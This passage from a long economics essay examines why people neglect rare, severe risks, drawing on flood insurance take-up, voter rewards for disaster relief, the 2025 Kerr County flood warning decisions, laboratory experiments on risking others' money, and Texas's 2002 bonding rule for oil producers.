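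The increase does not always fade. Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, found that after Hurricane Sandy the increase in take-up inside the high-risk zone was gone after three years, while the increase just outside it lasted. Perhaps people outside the zone had learned of a risk that was not on the flood map, while those inside had only been reminded for a time of a risk they already knew about.

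### Treating a small chance as no chance

Howard Kunreuther, an economist who spent decades studying disaster insurance, argued that three habits keep households from insuring against floods. People treat a probability below some threshold as zero. They consider the risk one year at a time. And they think of insurance as an investment, so they drop a policy that has not paid out.

The first two habits reinforce each other. Suppose a homeowner ignores any chance below 2%. If the chance of a flood this year is 1%, she will pay nothing for a one-year policy, however large the possible loss. But over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one flood is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. That is far above her threshold, so she might gladly buy a single 30-year policy even though she would refuse a one-year policy every year. As for the third habit, a 1% annual risk leaves a 90% chance of going ten years without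 a claim, so about nine in ten policyholders will have paid ten premiums and received nothing.

Unlike many of the students who pressed buttons, a homeowner with these habits may know the odds well. If so, she underweights the risk rather than underestimating it.

Paul Slovic and colleagues tested the idea in the laboratory in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977). They offered people insurance against losses that differed in size and probability but had the same expected loss. People were more willing to insure against likely small losses than unlikely large ones. Expected utility theory predicts the reverse. For modest stakes, the amount above the expected loss that a risk-averse person will pay for insurance is roughly proportional to the variance of the loss, *p*(1 − *p*)*L*², where *p* is the probability of the loss and *L* is its size. A 50% chance of losing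 $2 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1,000 both have an expected loss of $1, but the variance is 1 for the first and 999 for the second, so a risk-averse person should be willing to pay more to insure against the second.

When households do not insure against floods, their behavior seems to contradict Kahneman and Tversky's finding that most people would accept a small certain loss to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of a large one. *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993), an experiment by McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, suggests how both could happen. People bid for insurance, and when the loss was rare, their bids fell into two clusters, one at zero and the other far above the expected loss.

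An average hides this kind of split. Imagine 100 people bidding for insurance against a 1% chance of losing $400, an expected loss of $4. Sixty bid nothing and forty bid $10. The average bid is $4, which on its own would suggest that the group weighed the risk correctly, although no one in it did. If an insurer charges $5, the forty buy and the sixty go unprotected. Cutting the price to $3 brings in no new customers, because the sixty will not pay anything.

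The threshold account explains the zeros but not the very high bids. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, draws on later research suggesting that bids differ because people who worry more have a lower threshold, and so pay attention to risks that others dismiss. He adds that real insurance markets often divide similarly, with anxious people buying cover and overconfident people going without.

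### Price, cash and the hope of rescue

High premiums don't seem to fully explain why households go without flood insurance. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues identified about 2.2 million houses for which a year's premium was no more than the expected yearly loss. Any risk-averse owner who could afford the premium should insure fully at that price, yet 60% of these houses had no flood policy.

A cautious economist might not read the 60% as a measure of irrationality, for two reasons. The premiums for uninsured houses are estimates, based on what insured neighbours pay. Damage models also err in both directions, so some of the houses whose predicted losses exceed the premium will have predictions that are too high. The broader finding, that 88% of these households have too little cover, needs even more caution, because nearly a quarter of the underinsured hold the largest policy the federal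 program sells, which pays up to $250,000, and so are hardly ignoring floods.

Evidence is mixed on how much the price of flood insurance affects demand. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues cite earlier work in which demand hardly changed with the premium, which is what we would expect if many people valued cover at zero. But Insurance Business' *Booming private flood insurance hasn't solved America's coverage crisis* reports research from December 2025 in which recent premium increases substantially reduced take-up, with steep falls in poorer communities.

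Poorer households may go without insurance because they can't afford it, not because they misjudge the risk. Qin and Voorheis used confidential census records to study homeowners without a mortgage, who have no lender requiring them to insure. Their data cover home insurance in general, not just flood policies. Premiums averaged 10–15% of income for the poorest twentieth of these households and less than 1% for the richest. Uninsured owners had lower incomes than insured ones, and more of them lived in floodplains.

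But neither price nor lack of cash can explain why many more households buy insurance after a flood. The price stays about the same, and most flood victims have less money than before.

The remaining possible explanation is that households hope the government will rescue them. Governments can't credibly promise to abandon disaster victims, and people who know this have less reason to insure, an effect economists call charity hazard. If this is why a homeowner doesn't insure, she is more like the judgment-proof dam owner, because she is leaving part of the loss to taxpayers.

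According to *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), natural disasters did an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year to American property and crops between 1985 and 2004, and the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief. That is 18 cents for each dollar of damage, and some of that relief went to farmers and local governments. A homeowner who has an expected flood loss of $1,000 a year and counts on aid for 18% of it has an expected loss of $820 after aid. If she is indifferent to risk, she has good reason to refuse a policy that costs $900 a year, but not one that costs $500.

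By the election of 2004, relief had risen to 59 cents per dollar of damage. A homeowner who counted on that much would have an expected loss of only $410, so she might sensibly refuse the $500 policy too. Aid on this scale could explain much of the missing insurance if homeowners received it, but MPR News reports that FEMA aid often covers just a fraction of the cost of repairs. Someone who goes uninsured because she expects the government to rebuild her house is probably mistaken about the aid, even if she judges the risk of a flood correctly.

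Researchers have trouble measuring how much disaster aid reduces insurance coverage, because a flood that brings aid also alarms people, which can affect whether they buy insurance. Federal rules also require many people who accept disaster grants to keep flood insurance afterwards, so aid can raise or lower coverage. A homeowner who wanted taxpayers to bear her risk could buy a federal policy instead of relying on aid, since the federal program has been running a deficit of roughly $1.4 billion a year.

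I think no single cause is enough to explain all this, but forgetting and the neglect of small chances are hard to leave out, because they are the only causes that fit how insurance cover rises and then falls after a flood in places that stayed dry.

### What voters reward

Governments can prevent floods as well as pay for them afterwards, and how much they prevent depends partly on what wins votes. Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, county by county. Their model was:

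incumbent party's vote = county effect + year effect + *β*₁ × damage + *β*₂ × relief + *β*₃ × preparedness + *β*₄ × previous vote

The vote is measured as a percentage. Damage, relief and preparedness are each measured as the logarithm of one plus the dollars per person over the three years before the election. County and year effects control for permanent differences between counties and for national changes from year to year, so the estimates depend on changes within counties.

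Disaster relief won votes, with a coefficient of 0.454. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points (0.454 × ln(11/2)), which works out at roughly $27,000 per extra vote. The coefficient for preparedness spending was −0.136, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while grants to towns for clearing debris had no effect.

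Preparedness nevertheless saved far more than it cost. A 1% increase in spending on it, about $6.7 million, reduced damage over the next four-year election cycle by 0.105%, or $49.4 million. Each dollar saved about $7.37 in that cycle. Healy and Malhotra estimated that the total was about $15 when they included later cycles, assuming a 4% interest rate and that flood defences and similar investments lose 6% of their value each year. Yet the government spent only $195 million a year on preparedness, a fifteenth of what it spent on relief.

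The $15 estimate has a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27, based on the standard error of the 0.105% figure, though even $3 would justify the spending. The estimate is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the next project may be worth less. Most of the disasters in the data were ordinary storms and floods, so the study shows that voters fail to reward prevention in general but doesn't show that they especially neglect the rarest catastrophes.

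Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief and 20% wanted the opposite. They also asked people to judge a hypothetical governor who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention raised support for the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

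Answering a survey commits people to nothing, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found eleven referendums that dealt only with disaster preparedness and that state legislatures had put on general-election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects over a similar period. The sample is small, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster, when support for prevention may have been unusually high.

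The two studies can be reconciled if voters reward prevention when they know about it. Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had spent, and a referendum prints the proposal on the ballot. In an ordinary election, few voters know whether the president paid for a levee, but a family remembers a relief cheque. Healy and Malhotra found that voters ignored even large preparedness projects, but they had no data on media coverage, so they could not test whether publicity would have helped. Politicians may also misread the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think people care more about help after a disaster than preparation for one. Either way, a president who wants votes has more reason to spend on relief.

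### Kerr County before the flood of July 2025

On 4 July 2025 the Guadalupe River in Kerr County, Texas, rose more than 32 feet. Nearly 100 people had died in the county by 10 July, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Officials had considered a better flood warning system for years but had not built one.

Kerr County officials knew about the danger. A 1988 summary of past floods, quoted in Axios' *Why Kerr County lost bid for flood warning funds* (2025), recommended that the county do more to provide early warning. In 2016 the county and the river authority spent $50,000 on an engineering study, which found that the area had a "greater risk of flash flooding than most regions of the U.S." (ABC News, 2025). That year a county commissioner, Tom Moser, told his colleagues that the area was one of the most likely in Texas to have flash floods.

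Kerr County's river gauges did not feed into a central system, and some river crossings lacked adequate warnings. The proposal that followed would have cost just under $1 million, according to Michigan Public (2025). A later county document described by WKBW lists high-water detectors, rain sensors, automatic barriers at crossings and a web-based platform. The county dropped sirens from its proposal after objections, including one from a commissioner who disliked the thought of them going off in the middle of the night. Another commissioner voted against applying for a grant and called the project "a little extravagant for Kerr County", according to minutes reported by Good Morning America.

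Kerr County asked the state for money for a flood warning system and was turned down in both 2017 and 2018, according to Newser's *Kerr County Requested Money for Flood Warning System. Texas Said No*. The river authority tried again in 2024, and the state offered a $50,000 grant. ProPublica reports that the authority could have borrowed the other $950,000 and repaid it over thirty years. Local officials were not sure they could repay it and declined. After the flood, the county's chief executive, Judge Rob Kelly, said of the earlier plans that "the public reeled at the cost".

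The proposed $1 million system would have cost about $18 for each of the county's 54,000 residents. Viscusi and Zeckhauser value preventing one expected death at $9 million, so the system would be worth buying if it prevented a ninth of an expected death. Suppose a flood that kills 100 people comes once a century and the equipment lasts ten years. The expected toll over that decade is ten deaths, and the system would need to prevent only about one in ninety of them. Nobody can say how many people it would have saved in 2025, especially without sirens, but it would not have needed to prevent many deaths to be worth its price.

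Kerr County residents who objected to the cost were partly neglecting a risk to themselves, like homeowners without insurance. But the river also draws holidaymakers, who neither vote nor pay property tax there, and many of the dead were children. The county was also waiting for state money, but the state left it to pay most of the bill. Officials had read the warnings and still did not act, but we can't tell from this case how much that was because they gave the risk too little weight and how much because people were unwilling to pay for others' safety.

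The money for flood warnings came after the flood, much as households buy insurance after one. By the summer of 2026 the county had put up new sirens, but Texas Standard's *Kerr County has new flood sirens* reports that officials had not finished the plan for when to sound them. Officials estimated that a full system, with more sirens, road warnings and gauges, would need at least $14 million. On the same assumptions as before, it would have to prevent about one in six deaths to be worth the price.

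## Experiments in which someone else bears the loss

Homeowners without flood insurance neglect a risk that is mostly their own. Experimenters have tested whether people take less care when the risk is someone else's by comparing choices that affect only the chooser with choices that affect another person. The results seem to conflict, mainly because the experiments put people in two different positions.

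Suppose a town owns the dam and hires an engineer to decide whether to reinforce it. She lives elsewhere, the town pays for any work, and her fee is the same whatever she decides, so she gains nothing by leaving people in danger. A private owner does gain, because he keeps the $20 million a year he doesn't spend, while the people downstream bear the risk. In laboratory experiments, people in the engineer's position are about as careful with others as with themselves, while people in the owner's position are often less careful with others.

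### Choosing for someone else

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, pooled 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. In each study, people chose between options that differed in risk, either for themselves or for someone who had no say. Overall, they took as much risk for others as for themselves. However, Polman and Wu (2020) found in a meta-analysis that people take slightly more risk for others.

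The overall result averages effects that run in opposite directions. People took more risk for others than for themselves in social matters, such as whether to ask someone out, and less in medical decisions. With money, they took more risk for others when the options were gains and less when the options were losses.

People choosing for themselves tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. The financial results therefore mean that people came closer to following expected value when they chose for others. Batteux and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a loss arouses weaker feelings when it happens to someone else.

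Social values theory fits the medical results better. It holds that a person deciding for someone else does what society approves of, while a person deciding for herself also considers everything else she cares about. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* applies this theory to physical safety. Society presumably approves of caution about other people's health. But doctors may also be protecting themselves. Batteux and colleagues cite evidence that doctors choose more conservatively for patients than for themselves because they fear the legal consequences. A doctor who might be sued is therefore not quite in the engineer's position.

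Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider (2015), in *Responsibility effects in decision making under risk*, looked for a general rule behind such differences. In their first experiment, in Munich, 48 people made 40 choices for themselves alone. Another 48 made the same choices for themselves and an anonymous person in the room, who would receive the same payoff. A typical choice was between €6 for sure and a 50% chance of €12. When the options were gains, people responsible for someone else were about 8 percentage points more likely to choose the safe option.

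Given a choice between losing €6 for certain and a 50% chance of losing €12, people responsible for someone else were about 3 percentage points less likely to choose the certain loss. That change is too small to distinguish from zero, but it differs significantly from the change for gains. A general rule of being careful with other people's money therefore doesn't seem to explain the change for gains, since it should apply to losses too.

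In their second experiment, Pahlke and colleagues tested other probabilities, using only gains. They had 120 people choose between guaranteed amounts and either a 90% or a 10% chance of winning €10. Responsibility made people about 11 points more likely to choose the guaranteed amount over the 90% chance, and about 3 points less likely to choose it over the 10% chance. As before, the decrease was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was.

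They explain this by proposing that responsibility exaggerates people's existing habits. Prospect theory describes these habits as a fourfold pattern, in which people avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. If responsibility strengthens the whole pattern, people who know the odds should be even more eager to protect others from an unlikely loss, such as a dam collapse, than to protect themselves.

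That is only a prediction, because every loss Pahlke and colleagues tested had a 50% probability. The weaker-feelings theory predicts the opposite. People who know the odds usually give a rare loss of their own too much weight. If they care less intensely about someone else's loss, they should give it a weight closer to its true probability, and so protect others less than themselves.

Vieider, Villegas-Palacio and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Risk taking for oneself and others*. They fitted a model to choices in which the decision-maker and another person again got equal payoffs. Responsibility for the other person exaggerated the distortion of very small and very large probabilities, for losses as well as gains. This corresponds to a lower δ in Tversky and Kahneman's formula for decision weights. If responsibility reduced δ from 0.69 to 0.60 (an invented figure), the weight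 of a 5% chance of loss would rise from about 11% to about 13%.

These results count against the simplest version of the thesis, that people neglect a rare harm merely because it will happen to someone else. An engineer with nothing to gain may well be more cautious about the dam than the residents would be. But the evidence on rare losses is thin, and results in this field have often conflicted. Pahlke and colleagues found that responsibility did not change loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Another group, which also equalised payoffs, found that responsibility reduced it.

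### Gambling at someone else's expense

Bixter and Luhmann (2014), in *Shared losses reduce sensitivity to risk*, put people in a position more like the private owner's. Participants chose repeatedly between a certain gain and a gamble that might win or lose a larger sum. In a standard gamble, the chooser bore the whole loss. In a shared gamble, half the loss fell on a partner, who got none of the winnings. In a matched gamble, the chooser could lose only as much as in a shared one, and the partner lost nothing.

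The table shows the incentives in a choice between a guaranteed $15 and a gamble with a 60% chance of winning $40 and a 40% chance of losing $40 ($20 in the matched version).

| Gamble | Expected value for the chooser | Expected value for the partner | Expected value for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $8 | $0 | $8 |
| Shared | $16 | −$8 | $8 |
| Matched | $16 | $0 | $16 |

Someone who cares only about her own expected winnings should take the shared and matched gambles and refuse the standard one, while someone who values her partner's money as much as her own should take only the matched gamble. Bixter and Luhmann found that people took shared gambles more readily than standard ones. There was no significant difference between shared and matched gambles, so the partner's possible loss had no detectable influence. The results were similar when people had met their partner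 face to face.

Arfer, Bixter and Luhmann (2015), in *Reputational concerns, not altruism, motivate restraint when gambling with other people's money*, tested what might restrain people from taking such gambles. They told half of their students that the partner would never learn their choices. These students took 28% of standard gambles and 41% of shared ones. They told the other half that the partner would see a full list of their choices and could discuss it with them afterwards. This second group took 36% of standard gambles and 35% of shared ones, so they did not favour gambles that put someone else's money at risk.

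In a second study, pairs of students spent 10 to 15 minutes asking each other increasingly personal questions before they gambled. The students took 42% of matched gambles and 41% of gambles that openly exposed their new acquaintance to a loss. When the acquaintance would blame any loss on a third person, the students took 48%. If concern for the acquaintance's money had held them back, who got the blame should not have mattered.

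Both studies were small, analyzing 34 and 32 students. The money was mostly hypothetical, since students expected only a $5 bonus if their winnings passed an undisclosed threshold. Offering the shared gambles may also have implied that it was acceptable to take them. Students took more of the gambles that someone else would be blamed for than of matched gambles that paid them the same, which simple indifference can't explain. Arfer and colleagues suggest, among other possibilities, that students saw the gambles blamed on someone else as special opportunities.

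If reputation is the main restraint, it will probably work badly for rare harms. Arfer and colleagues told students that their partners would see every choice, including gambles that turned out well, but people who live below a dam usually find out how carefully the owner maintained it only if it collapses. An owner who neglects the dam will probably keep his reputation, because a collapse is unlikely during his career.

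*Risking Other People's Money* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2013) found similar behavior in a large random sample, which matters because students playing for small sums may be unusually careless. Participants chose risks on behalf of others under different pay schemes, including a hedged contract, which shelters the decision-maker's own pay from the risk, and a tournament, which rewards outdoing a competitor. Both schemes led participants to expose others to more risk than a baseline without such incentives did, although more altruistic people responded less. In the published version, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2020) conclude that a lack of concern for other people's risk can flourish without "financial psychopaths". The experiment leaves out competition, regulation and bankers' own shareholdings, which also affect how real bankers behave.

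People don't always put their own money first. In 2014, Molly Crockett and colleagues reported an experiment in which people traded money against electric shocks, some for themselves and some for a stranger. They gave up more money to spare the stranger a shock than to spare themselves one, even though they could profit from the stranger's pain. But the harm was physical and certain, and it fell on one person. In a dam owner's decision, the harm is only a possibility and would fall on thousands of people.

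### One victim or many

Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ritschel wondered how corporate scandals could be so common when decades of experiments show people sharing money with strangers. They devised the Big Robber game, described in *Selfish to the Masses*, and ran it with 640 participants. Half of the participants, the robbers, each decided how much they would take from the earnings of 16 other people if they got the chance. They could take nothing, a tenth, a third or half. Taking half would give a robber about €100.

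About 56% of the robbers chose to take half. Over 80% took at least a third, and almost everyone took something. Yet when the same people could divide €10 with one other participant, who could not retaliate, they generally gave some of it away. They also behaved generously in other two-person games.

One possible explanation is that people dislike being much richer than others, but compare themselves with the others' average. Suppose someone can keep 10 units or split them evenly with one other person. Keeping everything gets her 5 more units than splitting, but creates a gap of 100 percentage points between their shares of the total. Now suppose she and 16 others have 10 units each, and she can take half of what the others have. If she does, she gains 80 units and ends up with 53% of the total, while each victim is left with 3%, a gap of only 50 points. If she dislikes each point of inequality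 as much as losing a tenth of a unit, she shares in the two-person game, because the inequality would be as bad for her as losing 10 units and she would gain only 5. But she takes from the group, because she gains 80 units and the inequality is only as bad for her as losing 5.

In this account, having more victims to feel sorry for makes no difference, because the robber compares herself with the average victim and never adds up the losses. The same habit would make the dam's risk look trivial. The expected loss of $90 million a year, spread over 10,000 people, is $9,000 each. An owner who thinks about the average resident weighs that $9,000 against his own $20 million, when he should weigh the full $90 million.

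However, the experiment doesn't prove that the number of victims made the difference. The robbers had about ten times as much money at stake as they did when dividing €10, and perhaps they would have taken €100 from one rich victim just as willingly. A cleaner test would keep the total gain and loss the same and vary only the number of people who share the loss. The harm was also no larger than the gain, since every euro the victims lost went to the robber, whereas the dam's owner saves $20 million by imposing an expected loss more than four times as large.

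Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues repeated the game with over 860 people, including finance professionals from several European countries (*From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*, 2024). They gave everyone a starting sum instead of making them earn it, which may make robbery feel less serious. When they offered students the same options as in the original game, 68% of the robbers took the maximum.

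In other versions, Bachler and colleagues let the robbers take everything, which was worth €100 to a student and €300 to a professional. Students deciding alone took an average of 69%, and finance professionals took 64%. The gap was not significant in most of the analyses that adjusted for differences such as age, gender and political views. They also tested the four-eyes principle, a common rule in finance that two people must agree on a decision. Pairs who discussed the decision by text chat took about as much as individuals. The victims, who were all students, expected finance professionals to take significantly more than students would.

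So we can explain why people harm large groups for money without assuming that their profession is unusually selfish, and adding a second decision-maker who shares the gain may do little to prevent it. But the robbers knew exactly what each victim would lose, so their choices show how people treat harm spread over a group, not how they treat a risk.

### Risk as an excuse

A dam owner can tell himself that his neglect will probably never hurt anyone. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, devised a way to distinguish this kind of excuse from ordinary selfishness. She first found the donation to the American Red Cross that each of 100 Stanford University students valued as much as $10 for themselves. The average was $17.30, so the students were fairly selfish even without any risk. Because Exley set the donation separately for each student, each found the two prizes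 equally attractive.

She then turned the prizes into lotteries that paid out with a probability between 5% and 95%, and measured the certain amount each student thought was as good as each lottery. In some choices, the lottery and the certain amount went to the same recipient, so students never had to choose between their own money and the Red Cross's. In others, one went to the student and the other to the Red Cross. A student who is selfish but consistent should react to risk the same way in both sets of choices.

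| Risk | Fall in value when the same recipient gets either payment | Fall in value when the student's money competes with the charity's |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance that the charity gets nothing | 8% | 32% |
| 50% chance that the charity gets nothing | About 50% | About 60% |
| 50% chance that the student gets nothing | About 50% | About 40% |

Students reacted almost identically to risks to themselves and risks to the charity when they did not have to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity. When they did have to choose, they became more averse to the charity's risk and less averse to their own. A typical student valued a certain $17.30 for the Red Cross as much as $10 for herself, but if the donation had a 5% chance of failing, she would give up only about $6.80 for it. Averaged over all the probabilities, having to choose reduced the value students placed on a lottery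 for the charity by about 10 percentage points and raised the value they placed on a lottery for themselves by about 5.

Students may have valued risky donations less because they suspected that the charity would waste the money or that the experimenter would not pass it on, but this can't explain why they valued risky payments to *themselves* more when the alternative was a donation. Exley found the same pattern in a second study, with 44 students, in which another participant took the place of the Red Cross, so the result is not specific to charities.

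Her main analysis covers only 57 of the first 100 students. It leaves out one who answered inconsistently and 42 who would not give up $10 even for a $30 donation, because she could not find a donation that those 42 valued as much as the $10. When she included them by assuming that they valued a $30 donation exactly as much as $10 for themselves, the effect became larger. That assumption must overstate how much some of them cared about the charity, so the smaller estimate is safer.

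People may also undervalue other people's losses because they can't tell how much a loss matters to someone else. *I Choose For You* (2026), an experimental study of choices on behalf of others, notes that Chakraborty and Henkel (2025) studied this by giving people comparable tasks that were just as uncertain but involved nobody else. This uncertainty may well contribute to selfishness in general, but it probably doesn't explain Exley's results. A student who is unsure how much good $17.30 will do is just as unsure when the donation is certain, and Exley had already adjusted the prizes for that.

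*A Model of Justification* (2020) describes the excuse mathematically. A person has a true preference, which may be selfish, and a set of preferences she would be willing to defend. She picks the option she truly likes best among those she could justify with at least one of the preferences she would defend. In Exley's experiment, all the defensible preferences value a dollar for the charity at least as much as a dollar for oneself, but they differ in their degree of risk aversion. None of them justifies keeping $8 instead of giving a certain $10. But a very risk-averse person might defensibly keep $8 instead of giving a 95% chance of $10, so a selfish person can keep the money by acting as if she were that risk-averse.

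The same model also covers cases where the odds are unknown. In an earlier experiment by Haisley and Weber, people used this uncertainty to keep more for themselves. Those who had just made a separate choice involving unknown odds tended not to do this, perhaps because they had already shown what they thought of such odds. A regulator might be able to use this by getting firms to say how large a risk to the public they would accept, and doing so before they know what reducing it would cost.

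Real disasters rarely come with stated odds, but risk is probably just as strong an excuse for not giving when the odds are unknown. Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2019), in *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving*, found that people used unknown odds as an excuse about as much as known ones. They did so more when the cost of giving was uncertain than when the benefit was.

These experiments involve gains, but a dam owner is deciding about losses, which reverses the excuse. He must choose between a certain cost to himself and a possible loss to others, so it suits him to be relaxed about their risk rather than alarmed by it. Dong and Zheng predicted this reversal in the registered plan for their experiment, *Risk as Excuses for Selfishness in Social Decisions* (2022). They expected people to accept more risk on a partner's behalf when their own money was at stake, and less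 risk on their own behalf. They also expected the excuse to be stronger for losses than for gains.

Dong and Zheng (2025), in *Morality Meets Risk*, report that people used risk as an excuse with losses as well as gains. The extent varied widely and depended on the size of the risk, their own attitude to risk, and their beliefs about other people's attitudes. Dong and Zheng attribute the behavior to people's wish to think well of themselves. Someone who exposes a partner to a loss would rather believe she is comfortable with risk than believe she cares little about the partner.

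This suggests how an externality could cause underweighting, as well as giving a well-informed owner a reason to ignore other people's losses. Suppose an owner has enough assets to pay for a collapse, but no court would make him pay. He cares half as much about the residents' losses as about his own. If he is consistent, he values their expected loss of $90 million a year at $45 million, and spends $20 million to prevent it. Now suppose that, because the harm is only a possibility, he gives it a third of the weight it would otherwise have. He values it at $15 million and leaves the dam alone. Neither his limited concern for strangers nor his optimism about the risk would have stopped him on its own. If he had been paying for the losses himself, he would not have needed that optimism as an excuse.

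### Rare, severe harms to many people

Few experiments combine a very small probability, a severe harm and a large number of victims. Each of the main experiments described above lacks at least two of these features.

| Experiment | Chance of the bad outcome for others | Number of others | Most that one of them could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pahlke and colleagues, choices about losses | 50% | One | €20 |
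| Arfer and colleagues | 20–50% | One | $30, mostly hypothetical |
| Big Robber game | Certain, if robbed | Sixteen | Half their earnings, about €6 on average |
| Exley | 5–95% | One charity or one student | A gain of up to $30 |

We can't simply extend Exley's results to the dam, because even the 5% risk in her experiment is fifty times the dam's 1 in 1,000 annual chance of collapse. The students in her experiment also had a motive to exaggerate the chance that a donation would fail, whereas a dam owner has a motive to play down the chance of a collapse. The work of Vieider and colleagues suggests that people who know the odds may give such a small chance extra weight when they are responsible for others. But they may also find the chance easier to dismiss when safety costs them money. No experiment described here measures which effect is stronger.

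Learning the odds from experience could make the neglect worse. People who learned about gambles by pressing buttons often missed a rare loss because it had not yet happened to them. In the experiments on harm to others, people read the odds or knew exactly what they were taking. A useful experiment would let people learn the odds by trying while someone else bears the losses. A person who profits from each safe round and has never seen a bad one would have a misleading sample and a reason not to look further.

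Researchers can make the probabilities smaller and the groups larger, but they can't ethically expose strangers to death or ruin. For harms that severe, the best available evidence comes from real industries, especially where a change in the law made firms pay for damage they could previously leave to others.

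## Texas oil drillers before and after compulsory insurance

In 2002 Texas began requiring every oil and gas producer to carry a form of insurance against leaving pollution behind. Until then many small producers had been judgment-proof, meaning they could do more damage than they could pay for, like the dam owner whose $900 million company could do $90 billion of damage. The rule made them start paying for harm they could previously have left to others.

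Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how we should expect judgment-proof firms to behave. Suppose a firm with assets *A* has a probability *p* of causing an accident that does damage *L*. The expected loss is *p* × *L*, but the firm can't pay more than it owns, so it expects to pay only

*p* × min(*L*, *A*)

where min(*L*, *A*) is the smaller of the damage and the assets. The table applies this to a driller who has $1 million and a 1% chance of an accident each year.

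| Damage from an accident | Expected loss per year | What the driller expects to pay per year | Driller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | 100% |
| $1 million | $10,000 | $10,000 | 100% |
| $10 million | $100,000 | $10,000 | 10% |
| $100 million | $1 million | $10,000 | 1% |

The gap exists even though this driller knows the odds exactly, and it is widest for rare, severe harms. A 10% chance of doing $1 million of damage and a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $100 million both have an expected loss of $100,000 a year, but he expects to pay $100,000 for the first and $1,000 for the second.

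A judgment-proof firm takes too little care. Suppose equipment costing $8,000 a year would halve the chance of a $10 million accident. It would prevent $50,000 of expected damage a year but save the driller only $5,000, so he doesn't buy it. He may also drill wells that do more expected damage than they earn. A well that earns $50,000 a year before accidents is profitable for him, even though its expected damage is $100,000 a year. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

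All this assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care, so it has a stronger incentive to take care. If a court would accept the equipment as proper care, buying it would eliminate the driller's entire expected payment of $10,000, so he would buy it. A driller with only $500,000 would still refuse, because his expected payment is only $5,000.

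Judgment-proof firms also have little reason to insure voluntarily. Full cover against the $10 million accident would cost the driller $100,000 a year at a fair price, and $90,000 of that would pay for damage he could otherwise leave to other people. Shavell proved that a firm indifferent to risk would never buy such cover, and that a risk-averse one would buy it only if its assets exceeded a certain level. Going without insurance makes financial sense for this driller, although it is often a mistake for a family on a floodplain.

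### The Texas bond

An oil well can do far more damage than a small producer can pay for. If drillers lose control of the pressure, the well may blow out, spreading oil over a wide area and sometimes catching fire. The total cost can reach tens of millions of dollars. A worn-out well can also slowly contaminate groundwater unless its owner plugs it with cement. Plugging costs thousands of dollars, and an owner who dissolves his company first leaves the state with an "orphan well" to plug.

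In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied what happened when Texas made this harder. Most of the state's producers were tiny. According to his online appendix, four-fifths of them had revenue below about $1.05 million a year, and a fifth had less than $27,000. An earlier version of the study, in his dissertation, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), reports that in 2001 and 2002 the state collected $1.7 million of the $5.2 million in fines it had imposed. Fines most often went unpaid because the company had closed and had no assets.

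In 1991 Texas introduced a partial requirement for oil producers to post a bond, a sum the state can claim if a producer leaves pollution or unplugged wells behind. Producers with a good record could instead pay a $100 "Good Guy Fee", and did so in about three-quarters of licence renewals. In June 2001 the legislature abolished that option, so every producer needed a bond. Producers could post either $2 per foot of well depth or a flat amount of $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, or $250,000 for 100 or more.

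Producers could deposit their own money, but 97% bought a surety bond. The insurer promises to pay the state and can then try to recover the money from the producer. Insurers typically charged 1–2.5% of the bond's value per year. For producers with weak finances or a bad safety record, the price could exceed 10–15%, and the insurer might also demand collateral. At those rates, a $25,000 bond would cost a safe producer about $500 a year and a risky one $3,750 or more.

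### Why the timing matters

The rule applied to each producer from its first annual licence renewal between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator sets the renewal month by the anniversary of a firm's first filing, so firms could not choose a later one. Because the start dates were staggered, it is easier to separate the rule's effects from those of a change in the oil price than if the rule had applied to everyone on the same day.

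A producer with a March renewal therefore needed a bond eleven months before one with a February renewal, for reasons unrelated to how either ran its wells. Boomhower found no significant differences in output or number of leases between firms with different renewal months. In any month of that year, he could compare producers who already had bonds with similar producers who did not yet need them and faced the same oil price.

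The rule pushed out about 5–7% of producers, on top of those who would have left anyway. About 5,300 firms were producing in 2001, so that is roughly 300 firms. The table shows the share of producers already in business before 1997 that left each year, with years running from March to February.

| Size of producer | 2001 | 2002 (rule introduced) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
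| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

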